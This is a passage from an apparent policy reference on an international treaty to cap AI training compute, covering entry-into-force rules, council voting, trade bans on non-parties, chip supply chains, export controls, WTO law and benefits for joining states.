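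Naming the United States and China and applying a share rule to everyone else would be simpler. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, similarly needed ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union plus 40 other states. Naming a state does little harm if the treaty would be worthless without it. That is true of the United States and China, but it was not true of all 44 states named in the test ban. A compute limit might start once the United States and China had ratified, along with states holding at least half of the remaining chips. In the example, either the European Union or all the other countries together could supply that half, so neither could block the treaty alone.

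The drafters should use the shares from a fixed past date and list them in an annex, so that no one can gain influence by buying chips or dispute the count when the treaty is due to enter into force. They should also compare the required coalition with the tipping point discussed earlier, since a treaty that starts below that point may lose members instead of gaining them.

A country's share of the world's AI chips doesn't show whether it can supply states outside the treaty. The Netherlands has a small share, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which is also essential, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Adding every supplier to the list of required states would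 recreate the test ban's problem, and Taiwan could not ratify anyway. The United States and China could instead delay their own ratifications until the suppliers had made firm commitments.

If the conditions proved too strict, members could follow the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. It set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, so it took effect in 1969 among the states that had done so. Cuba, the last country in the region to ratify, did so in 2002. A compute treaty could also apply the training cap provisionally from signature, to prevent a rush of large training runs while parliaments debated ratification.

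### What the AI drafts say

The MIRI draft does not say what brings it into force. It mentions entry into force only in the definition of post-training, two 120-day deadlines for chips, and the timing of the first review conference. Its two-member Council evidently needs both the United States and China, but the draft does not make their ratification a condition for entry into force.

An appendix describes how the agreement might grow. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and it starts well short of a treaty:

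| Stage | The United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration and promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI | May help monitor AI and share information; begin talks on a coalition |
| 2 | Exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and give notice of very large training runs | Begin to disclose data centres and large models voluntarily, in the same format |
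| 3 | Lead negotiations on the limits and test inspections | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
| 4 | Carry out the full agreement | Take part in the full agreement |

Two later stages cover the safety research needed for superintelligence and then its careful development. The early steps would let a third country learn the reporting system before it had to accept a cap. But the two leading states would have tested the inspections and largely settled the limits before many others had any formal role. If stages 1 to 3 took several years, other countries could also accumulate chips in the meantime, with no duty to stop.

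Miotti's 2023 draft is much clearer about joining and is open to any state, but two states with almost no AI chips could bring it into force. It gives no state a special seat. A yearly conference of all the parties reviews the thresholds, and an agency that the parties have yet to negotiate would later adjust them. The draft has no transition period for states that join late, so all its duties, including the ban on possessing models above the limit, would apply as soon as the treaty took effect for them.

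Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, say their proposed treaty "would need to include the US and China", but their list of provisions has no rule on accession or entry into force. Their treaty would be easier to accept, because it would pause a model only if government AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. Those institutes would also set and revise the compute threshold, but many countries don't have one. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in 2025, even China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. They mention a suggestion that regional institutes could support states without their own. A treaty of this kind would need to specify whether such states could vote on the threshold through a regional institute or would have to accept the threshold set by others.

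Combining the three drafts would fill most of these gaps. The treaty could be open to all states, as Miotti's is, and require the participation of the two countries that Scholefield and colleagues consider essential. The stages in the MIRI appendix could then prepare other governments to join on the first day.

### Is control by two states fair?

Suppose Brazil joined the treaty in the MIRI draft. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve its medium-sized training runs in person, and the technical body would give those two governments everything it learned in Brazil. The two could amend any article by agreeing between themselves. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it unless the treaty says otherwise. The draft appears to bind every party, because amendments take effect once the Council agrees. If Brazil objected, it could leave only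 with twelve months' notice and after giving up its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects which states hold power. No agreement can work without the United States and China, and each will insist on checking the other's compliance for itself. Limiting the number of states that must approve a change also lets the parties update the treaty quickly as AI changes. They expect the Council to grow, perhaps to include states with significant power or particular influence over AI, but leave its membership to the negotiators. Council members also pay the regular budget, so Brazil would not have to fund a body it did not control.

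A stronger reply is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep the weapons it forbids to the rest, whereas the MIRI draft applies the same training cap to everyone. The United States and China would give up more than Brazil, since they have the most advanced developers. But states would not be treated entirely equally, because American and Chinese companies would keep the powerful models they had already trained. The draft also allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could hurt the agreement if others see it as unfair.

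Speed is a weaker reason for keeping the council small than the draft claims. The head of the technical body can already tighten thresholds alone for thirty days, so treaty amendments do not need to be as quick. A larger council would not have to be slow either. Suppose each member has a 90 percent chance of supporting a sensible proposal, independently of the others. A council of two that needs consensus adopts it 81 percent of the time, and a council of ten only 35 percent. But if the ten decide by a two-thirds majority that must include the United States and China, they adopt it about 81 percent of the time. Vetoes cause the delay, and the other eight members can have votes without vetoes.

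Such a change would be harder than the draft's references to expansion imply. Enlarging the Council requires an amendment that both founders accept, and they have good reason to refuse because the consensus rule would give each new member a full veto. Even if they agreed, a third member would have no right to approve training runs or receive all the reports, because the articles on inspectors and information name the United States and China.

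The Antarctic model would suit both sides better. The founders would keep their permanent seats and vetoes, and any other party that supplied enough inspectors or controlled an essential part of the chip industry would get a vote automatically. The treaty could also protect parties without a seat by providing that an amendment adding to their duties would not bind them until a majority of them had accepted it. The founders could still tighten the training threshold at short notice, but they could no longer change the rest of the treaty by themselves.

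## Restricting trade and chip supply to non-parties

Once a treaty limiting compute is in force, its members must decide what to keep trading with states outside it. The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol, whose parties agreed to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with states that had not joined. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, including all the major producers, and membership became universal in 2009.

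### The trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The bans took effect one at a time. The first group of chemicals consisted mainly of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. For these, the current text in UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets the following order:

1. From 1 January 1990, parties may not import the chemicals from a non-party.
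2. By 1 January 1992, they draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties that have not objected to the list must ban those imports within a year of its taking effect.
3. From 1 January 1993, they may not export the chemicals to a non-party.
4. By 1 January 1994, they decide whether they can also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

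Parties must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies or credit for such exports.

The import ban stopped outsiders from building CFC factories to supply members' markets. The export ban hurt outsiders that bought their CFCs from members. In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, the export ban covered only developing-country parties. Industrial countries could still export to non-parties, but another article stopped them from subtracting those sales when they calculated their national consumption. If a country made 110 units and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption was counted as 90 before 1993 and 110 from then on, so each such sale used up part of its own limit. Members of a compute treaty with a production quota could count chips sold to outsiders in the same way.

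Paragraph 8 lets a non-party keep trading with parties if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself by refusing to trade with other non-parties, so that they cannot use it to get around the restrictions. The 1987 exemption covered only parties' imports from such a state, but the current one also covers their exports to it.

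Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. Members that were slow to ratify an amendment adding a chemical therefore risked losing trade in that chemical. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified these amendments faster when they had liberalised trade. A compute treaty could similarly treat a state as a non-party when it seeks new chips if it accepted the original training cap but refused a tighter one.

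### Did the bans bring everyone in?

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the trade restriction the main incentive to join. In his account, the parties never had to carry out the threat, and states believed it because the ban also helped members by limiting leakage. The parties dropped the last ban on the list, which covered goods made with CFCs, because experts found it impracticable, and it turned out to be unnecessary.

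*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) finds that the Montreal Protocol itself increased research and innovation on substitutes for CFCs. This counts against a common alternative explanation for the treaty's success, that joining cost little because companies already had cheap substitutes. If the finding is right, the treaty helped to lower that cost. The finding doesn't show how much the trade bans contributed, because the limits on members' own consumption also gave companies a reason to look for substitutes.

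The dates on which countries joined also leave it unclear how much the trade bans mattered. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, as one would expect if the bans mattered. But China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. Both could make their own CFCs, so an export ban threatened them less. The bans probably mattered most to countries that depended on exports, while the funding probably mattered more to large countries that could make their own CFCs.

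Barrett lists other advantages of the ozone treaty that an AI treaty would lack. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. NVIDIA has no harmless substitute to sell to a customer who wants to train a larger model. Countries would therefore give up more by joining an AI treaty, and a chip ban would have to outweigh a larger loss than the CFC bans did.

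He also warns that more severe penalties tend to be less credible, and that penalties must apply to members that break the rules as well as to outsiders. Otherwise a state could join to escape the penalty and then ignore its obligations. Under a compute treaty, a member caught conducting a forbidden training run should also lose its supply of new chips.

### Chemicals and waste

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin, which parties may transfer only to one another, in small amounts and for a few purposes. The other two cover chemicals with more civilian uses, and these are closer to the problem of AI chips. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe the rules:

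| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | Phosgene, used in making plastics |
| Commercial production | Not in large quantities | Sometimes in large quantities |
| Sale to non-parties | Banned since 29 April 2000 | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Purchase from non-parties | Banned since 29 April 2000 | Allowed |

The buyer's government issues an end-use certificate stating what it is receiving, how much, who will use it and for what purpose, and promising that nobody will make weapons with it or pass it on. The text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also required these certificates for Schedule 2 sales during the Convention's first three years, so outsiders had three years' notice before those sales were banned. The ban exempts some low-concentration mixtures and consumer goods packed for retail sale.

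Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the OPCW, write that the trade measures have promoted universal membership, but they do not test this claim. The best evidence comes from the United States, where chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997 and warned that they could otherwise lose up to $600 million a year in sales. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out despite the ban. A trade ban seems able to persuade a government to join if its exporters would otherwise lose sales, but not if it stays out for military reasons.

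The Basel Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, bans parties from trading this waste with non-parties unless they have a separate agreement with equivalent protections. The United States never ratified the convention but has used such agreements to keep trading with parties. The exception protects the environment if the agreements are equivalent, but it gives the United States little reason to join.

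A trade ban also isolates the members from everyone else. Deltas and Thakur (2023), in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how joining the Basel Convention would change a country's total trade in waste, depending on how many countries had already joined:

| Countries already in | Change in the joining country's waste trade |
|---|---|
| 50% | −42% |
| 60% | −26% |
| 70% | +2% |
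| 80% | +54% |
| 90% | +159% |

These are preliminary results from conference slides, and the data include harmless waste, which the ban does not cover. But the reversal at about 70 percent resembles the tipping point in the penalty model described earlier. Deltas and Thakur also find that countries that stood to gain more waste trade tended to join sooner. For an AI treaty, whether the members include the chip suppliers matters more than how many members there are. A treaty with five members could offer a newcomer almost all the chips on the market if those five controlled the supply.

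### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Article VI of the MIRI draft brings chip production and sales under the treaty's technical body, which must track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. If inspectors can't monitor a factory, it has to stop making AI chips. The rule for each sale depends on the goods and the buyer:

| What is sold | To a party | To a non-party |
|---|---|---|
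| AI chips | Presumed approved, and tracked | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Not restricted | Only if the technical body authorises it |

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because AI chips typically have a useful life of a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The rule covers equipment sales "within or between Parties", so China could veto a shipment of Dutch machines to a factory in Arizona, and the United States could veto a Chinese toolmaker's sale to a Chinese factory. Each government would control the other's future chip production, which might reassure them both but would also give each powerful leverage in unrelated disputes.

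A "presumption of denial" means that requests are refused unless there is a good reason to approve them. The draft gives no such reasons, and it has no exemption like Montreal's for a non-party that obeys the limits anyway. It also doesn't define "advanced" in the rule on other chips, so a non-party might need the technical body's permission to buy phone processors. That would make a measure against dangerous AI close to a technology embargo. The treatment of chemicals suggests a better rule: an outright ban for AI chips, end-use certificates for other advanced chips, and no restriction on ordinary consumer goods.

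Article VI does not stop non-parties from renting chips in members' inspected data centres. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also ban such rentals, or even the use of AI models through an API.

### Who supplies the chips

A ban could work because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. The table gives market shares from 2025. The memory shares are second-quarter estimates by the market analysts Counterpoint Research, and the order of the two smaller makers has since varied.

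| Step | Leading companies | Share | Governments with direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | NVIDIA | The vast majority | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| Building extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21% and 17% | South Korea and the United States |

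The two governments on the MIRI draft's Executive Council directly control only chip design and part of the memory supply. The United States has a legal tool for reaching the rest, the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so the United States can forbid a Taiwanese factory to serve a particular customer. This power depends on allies tolerating it, and a treaty that the Netherlands and South Korea had joined would be a firmer basis for the ban.

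How quickly an export ban takes effect depends on which step of the chip supply chain it cuts off. A non-party that buys finished chips is affected at once. One with its own factories can keep using the lithography machines it already has, but it will run short of high-bandwidth memory once its stocks run out. Members facing such a state should therefore restrict memory exports first, and also stop repairing its machines and supplying spare parts. Article VI covers the "sale or transfer" of equipment, but it is unclear whether that includes repairs.

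The MIRI Technical Governance Team also expects an outsider's existing stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but this will not be enough. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, the state with 20,000 H100s would have about 11,800 left after five years. Yet if algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the state could use the improvements, those chips could do work that would take almost three million H100s today. A chip ban therefore needs the draft's limits on research as well, and even then it mainly delays outsiders.

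### What American export controls have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of Article VI, although a single government imposed them, and on a very large country with its own chip industry. Their lessons for a compute treaty depend on whether the treaty includes China or is directed partly against it.

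The United States has repeatedly reversed its chip export policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, with a default cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country until 2027. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. In April it had stopped sales to China of the H20, a weakened chip that NVIDIA designed to satisfy earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July and then asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for that chip with case-by-case review.

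A government that sees this has good reason to wait for the next reversal instead of joining a treaty. If China were a member, the draft would make such reversals harder, since no single exporting government could reopen sales to outsiders. A coalition without China would be most tempted to sell to China. Its members could agree that none of them would sell there without a joint decision, but NVIDIA and its competitors would lobby hard against such a clause.

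China has also refused chips that it was allowed to buy. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying NVIDIA's H20 and questioned NVIDIA about possible hidden controls in the chip. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls have failed because they pushed China to develop its own industry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than a shortage of money. Both may be right, since a ban can slow developers now and strengthen local chip makers later. Stronger Chinese chip makers are a serious drawback for a coalition without China. If China joined, its chip makers would be inspected like those of other members.

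In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. Workers replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company. At the price used earlier, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips. Together they would pass the threshold for the draft's training ban in a little over two days, but would need more than three years to match the largest training run known in 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A cluster of 140,000 chips could match the same run in six weeks.

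Large-scale smuggling needs a large country where buyers can install the chips without much fear of the police. If China joined the coalition, smugglers would lose their most important destination, and the coalition's inspectors could look for chips already there. Smaller networks supplying smaller states would remain. Without China, the coalition would have to stop the chips on their way through third countries, and the prosecutions suggest that it would often discover them too late.

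**Chinese production.** Jeffrey Kessler, an American export control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. NVIDIA makes millions. Still, 200,000 chips gathered in one place, each running at half the speed claimed for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading model at the time, could match the largest known training run of 2025 in about 74 days. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 such chips in 2026.

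Some of that capacity came from a failure of the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei front companies, enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips. Chinese factories can also make similar processors without ASML's most advanced machines, though less efficiently. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of such a machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

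Control over chip supply is the strongest reason to want China in the coalition. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Without China, the coalition could slow Chinese developers but not stop them, and China could supply other outsiders. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of its older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. If Chinese production grew, the state with 20,000 H100s might soon be able to replace them with Chinese chips.

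In the penalty model, retaliation by non-parties raises the number of members a coalition needs. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. After the Chinese and US presidents met, China suspended these controls for a year, and the United States suspended an expansion of its own export restrictions. China alone controlled enough of an essential supply to get a concession. Few other non-parties could do that, so a coalition that included China would face a much smaller threat of retaliation.

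**Rented computing.** The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding about 80 terabytes of training data. They took the data to a data centre where their employer had rented some 300 servers with NVIDIA chips. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the company could have exceeded the threshold for the draft's training ban in about five days. American export rules did not generally forbid such rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the government control them.

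If Malaysia were a party to the MIRI draft, inspectors would see this run, could stop it, and would learn something about the customer's work, which is an argument for leaving rentals open. But members would need to add up each customer's work across all their data centres. Otherwise, a developer could split a large project into runs small enough to need no permission. In a coalition without China, Chinese companies would probably be the largest foreign customers, and the coalition would have to decide whether to supervise them or push them towards Huawei.

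**Better algorithms.** DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, chips that NVIDIA had adapted to comply with the first American export controls. The model was competitive with leading American ones on its release in December 2024. At the speeds assumed earlier in this reference, the same training would have taken about 17 days, so real developers may need roughly three times as long as those figures suggest. Even so, the case shows that a good laboratory can train a competitive model with a modest number of chips.

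Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another gain of that size would let 5,000 chips do the work of 36,000, and monitoring chip exports would not reveal the change. The draft's research restrictions would apply to DeepSeek and its competitors only if China were a member. Otherwise, these companies could go on publishing their methods, which every other outsider could use.

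### Banning AI services from outside

Members can also ban imports of AI services from non-parties, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes. The ban would protect members' companies from cheaper competitors. Members may also want it for safety, because if an outsider builds a model more capable than any in the member states, merely running that model on members' chips becomes more dangerous.

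The Montreal Protocol's three kinds of import ban, on ozone-depleting chemicals, products containing them and products made with them, suggest how far members could restrict trade in AI. The first kind would cover chatbots sold from non-parties, which members could order payment companies and network operators to block. The second would cover products with a model inside, such as cars and telephones, and customs officers would need a list of them. The third would cover products made with a model's help, but nobody could tell a shirt designed that way from any other shirt. Members should probably stop at the second kind. Even the first would be hard to enforce if the developer published the model for anyone to download, though inspectors in member data centres could look for copies running there.

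A border tax would be a milder measure. Barrett describes how countries with a carbon price could charge importers the same price, so that foreign factories gained no advantage. A tax on foreign AI services equal to the cost of compliance would likewise protect members' companies, but it would not remove the incentive to free-ride.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's laws and regulators meet agreed standards. It would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. Participating states would ban exports of specialised AI hardware to uncertified jurisdictions. They would also ban imports from those jurisdictions of any goods whose supply chains "embody AI".

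This last ban resembles the one that the Montreal parties found impracticable, but certification avoids the tracing problem. A customs officer would need to know only where a shirt came from, not how it was designed. However, the ban would soon cover almost everything, because companies in most industries now use AI somewhere. Barrett's warning about severe penalties fully applies here, since an embargo on nearly all of a large economy's exports would hurt the members badly and few governments would believe the threat.

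Certification works better when it controls access to something narrower. Civil aviation is one of the proposal's models. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails may not add flights to the United States. It downgraded India in January 2014 and restored the country's rating in April 2015, after India had strengthened its regulator. A certificate that gave access to AI chips and to members' markets for AI services might have a similar effect.

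The word "jurisdiction" could cover Taiwan, as "fishing entity" does in fisheries agreements. A certificate might also suit a country that obeys the limits but does not want to join, as the Montreal Protocol's exemption did. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a compute treaty would have to make the certificate depend on military data centres too.

### What world trade law allows

Most potential outsiders belong to the WTO, so they could bring a complaint against a ban on trade in chips. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governs trade in goods, forbids its members from banning imports or exports and requires them to treat one another equally. If treaty members allowed chip sales to Brazil because it had joined the treaty, but denied them to India because it had not, they would appear to break both obligations and would need an exception.

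The security exception in Article XXI looks the most promising. It lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including trade in goods meant to supply a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that governments have wide discretion over what they consider necessary, but that judges can decide whether an emergency exists. It accepted Russia's restrictions on goods from Ukraine. In 2022 another panel rejected the American argument that world overcapacity in steel amounted to an emergency.

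Selling chips to an army would fit the first situation, but selling them to a civilian company is harder to fit into either, particularly if the buyer's country is friendly and has announced no plan to build a superintelligence. The members could argue that any unsupervised race is an emergency, but a ban that covered every non-party for decades would look more like a standing policy than an emergency measure. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security is not a matter for WTO judges to decide.

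Article XXI would much more clearly permit states to withhold the chips if the UN Security Council required them to, because it allows any action taken under UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. Since China has a veto, such a requirement is realistic only for a coalition that already includes China.

The general exceptions in Article XX do not require an emergency. One covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". WTO judges ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, and whether a less restrictive measure would work as well. In a 2001 case about a French ban on asbestos, they added that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. That would help members of an AI treaty defend trade restrictions, because experts disagree widely about the danger.

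### The shrimp-turtle case

Measures under Article XX must also avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". The leading case concerned sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. The United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not require their fishermen to protect turtles, in practice by fitting a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

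In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could in principle restrict imports to protect turtles beyond its own waters, but it ruled against how the United States had done so. The United States had required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions. It had refused shrimp caught with the required turtle-protection device if the country of origin lacked a certificate. It had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants, and had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants only four months.

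The United States then changed its rules to accept comparably effective programmes, and offered talks and technical help. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

Article VI of the MIRI draft repeats the original American mistake, because its presumption depends on whether a state has joined rather than on what it does. An outsider that kept every limit and admitted inspectors would still be denied chips. A clause modelled on Montreal's paragraph 8 would fix this. It would also help the restrictions pass the necessity test, since without it a complainant could point to an obvious alternative that was less restrictive and no less safe. The members should offer every outsider talks and the same period of notice, and accept different inspection methods if they work equally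 well.

The exemption would not protect a ban that failed for another reason. If members banned a foreign AI service because its model was above the cap, the developer's government could ask why an equally large American model from before the treaty was still on sale. Members could best answer that the rule depends on when a model was trained, not on nationality, but this would be convincing only if they also allowed foreign models from before that date.

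AI services sold over the internet fall mainly under a different agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. It requires each country to open its market only in the services it has promised to open, and for many countries these include computer services. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled that an American ban on internet gambling amounted to a quota of zero and so broke such a promise. The services agreement has similar exceptions for security and for human life, with the same condition about discrimination.

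Treaty members could also ask the WTO for a waiver. The WTO granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme whose participants ban trade in rough diamonds with non-participants to keep rebel armies from selling them. A waiver formally needs the approval of three-quarters of WTO members, but in practice they decide by consensus. A WTO member outside the treaty could therefore block the waiver, and might well do so if it wanted chips badly enough.

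WTO law may restrain treaty members less in practice than on paper. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, as the United States did over steel, and the panel's ruling then has no binding effect. A non-party harmed by the restrictions would probably retaliate instead of waiting. But a legally sound rule still matters to governments whose companies must give up sales, and exempting non-parties that comply makes it easier for those governments to defend the ban at home and keep it in place.

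## Offering benefits to states that join

Members of a treaty can penalise states that stay out by restricting trade with them, and they can also reward states that join. In the earlier example of ten states, the fifth state got 12 by staying out and 5 by joining, so a reward of more than 7 would lead it to join, just as a penalty of more than 7 would.

The reward has to be something that outsiders do not get. Suppose members develop medical AI models worth 8 to each state that uses them. If only members may use the models, the fifth state gets 13 by joining and 12 by staying out, so it joins. If the members publish the models, it gets 13 by joining and 20 by staying out. The state is better off than it would be without the models, but it still gains 7 more by staying out, so it has no new reason to join. Economists call a benefit that members can keep to themselves a club good, and one that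 reaches everyone a public good.

There may be good reasons to share benefits with all states, whether or not they join. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists growth in poorer countries and greater control over their own technology as motives, alongside winning other states' cooperation. But negotiators should not count on sharing with everyone to bring in members.

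### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol reserved its main benefit, financial help, for members. China and India stayed out in 1987 and said they would join only if they received money and technology. In June 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, which began work in January 1991. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, and the parties agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, mainly China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The protocol's bans on trade with non-members were also taking effect in those years, so the dates do not prove that the money persuaded the two countries to join.

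Industrial countries pay into the fund, roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues. It covers the extra cost of complying for developing countries, such as converting a refrigerator factory, training technicians or employing officials to keep the records. The aim is that joining should not leave a country worse off.

The Multilateral Fund lists budgets of between $450 million and $573 million for every three-year period from 1994 to 2023, and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Its budgets since 1991 total about $6.2 billion, but this overstates what donors have given because money carried over from one period is counted again in the next. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, about $429 million of the latest budget came from the previous period and other sources, and new contributions were $175.2 million a year.

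Donors do not always pay as much as experts say is needed. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their technical panel estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion would be needed for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million. That is 41 to 57 percent of the panel's estimate.

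The ten-year grace period was another benefit. It applied to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person, a definition quoted in IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). After later changes to the schedule, industrial countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. A grace period is valuable because a member can keep doing what the treaty restricts without facing the trade bans. The drawback is that the restricted activity continues, and China became the world's largest producer of CFCs during its extra years.

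### The promise of peaceful nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers technology instead of money. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties able to help others must cooperate in doing so. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites work by Klein and Patrick that examines this bargain as a model for AI. Under the bargain, states give up the weapon and accept inspections in return for access to the peaceful technology.

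Many developing countries complain that nuclear suppliers have not kept their side of the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive equipment without consulting the buyers. The IAEA's fund for technical help, recently around €90 million a year, depends on voluntary contributions. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 hoping to buy power reactors, but construction of its first one did not begin until 2022, partly because Egypt shelved its plans after the Chernobyl accident. Suppliers point out that Article IV does not oblige them to sell every kind of equipment to every party.

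A less common complaint, but a more important one for recruiting members, is that states could get much of the benefit without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA gives technical help to its own member states whether or not they have joined the treaty, so India, Pakistan and Israel could receive it. A 2008 exception to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules later let India buy reactors as well.

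The evidence is mixed on whether peaceful nuclear help spread the ability to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. The help may not have caused those programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Some of the agreements also predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that a nuclear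 power programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

The kind of help seems to matter a great deal. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if others had given them sensitive assistance, such as enrichment plants or bomb designs. In a compute treaty, chip-making equipment is the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant, and computing time in another country's data centre is perhaps closest to electricity from another country's reactor.

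### What the AI proposals offer

The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives the most specific list of benefits. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful purposes, and lower-income countries would get technical help. The list also includes the cost-sharing described earlier, and smaller countries that joined later would find much of the monitoring work already done.

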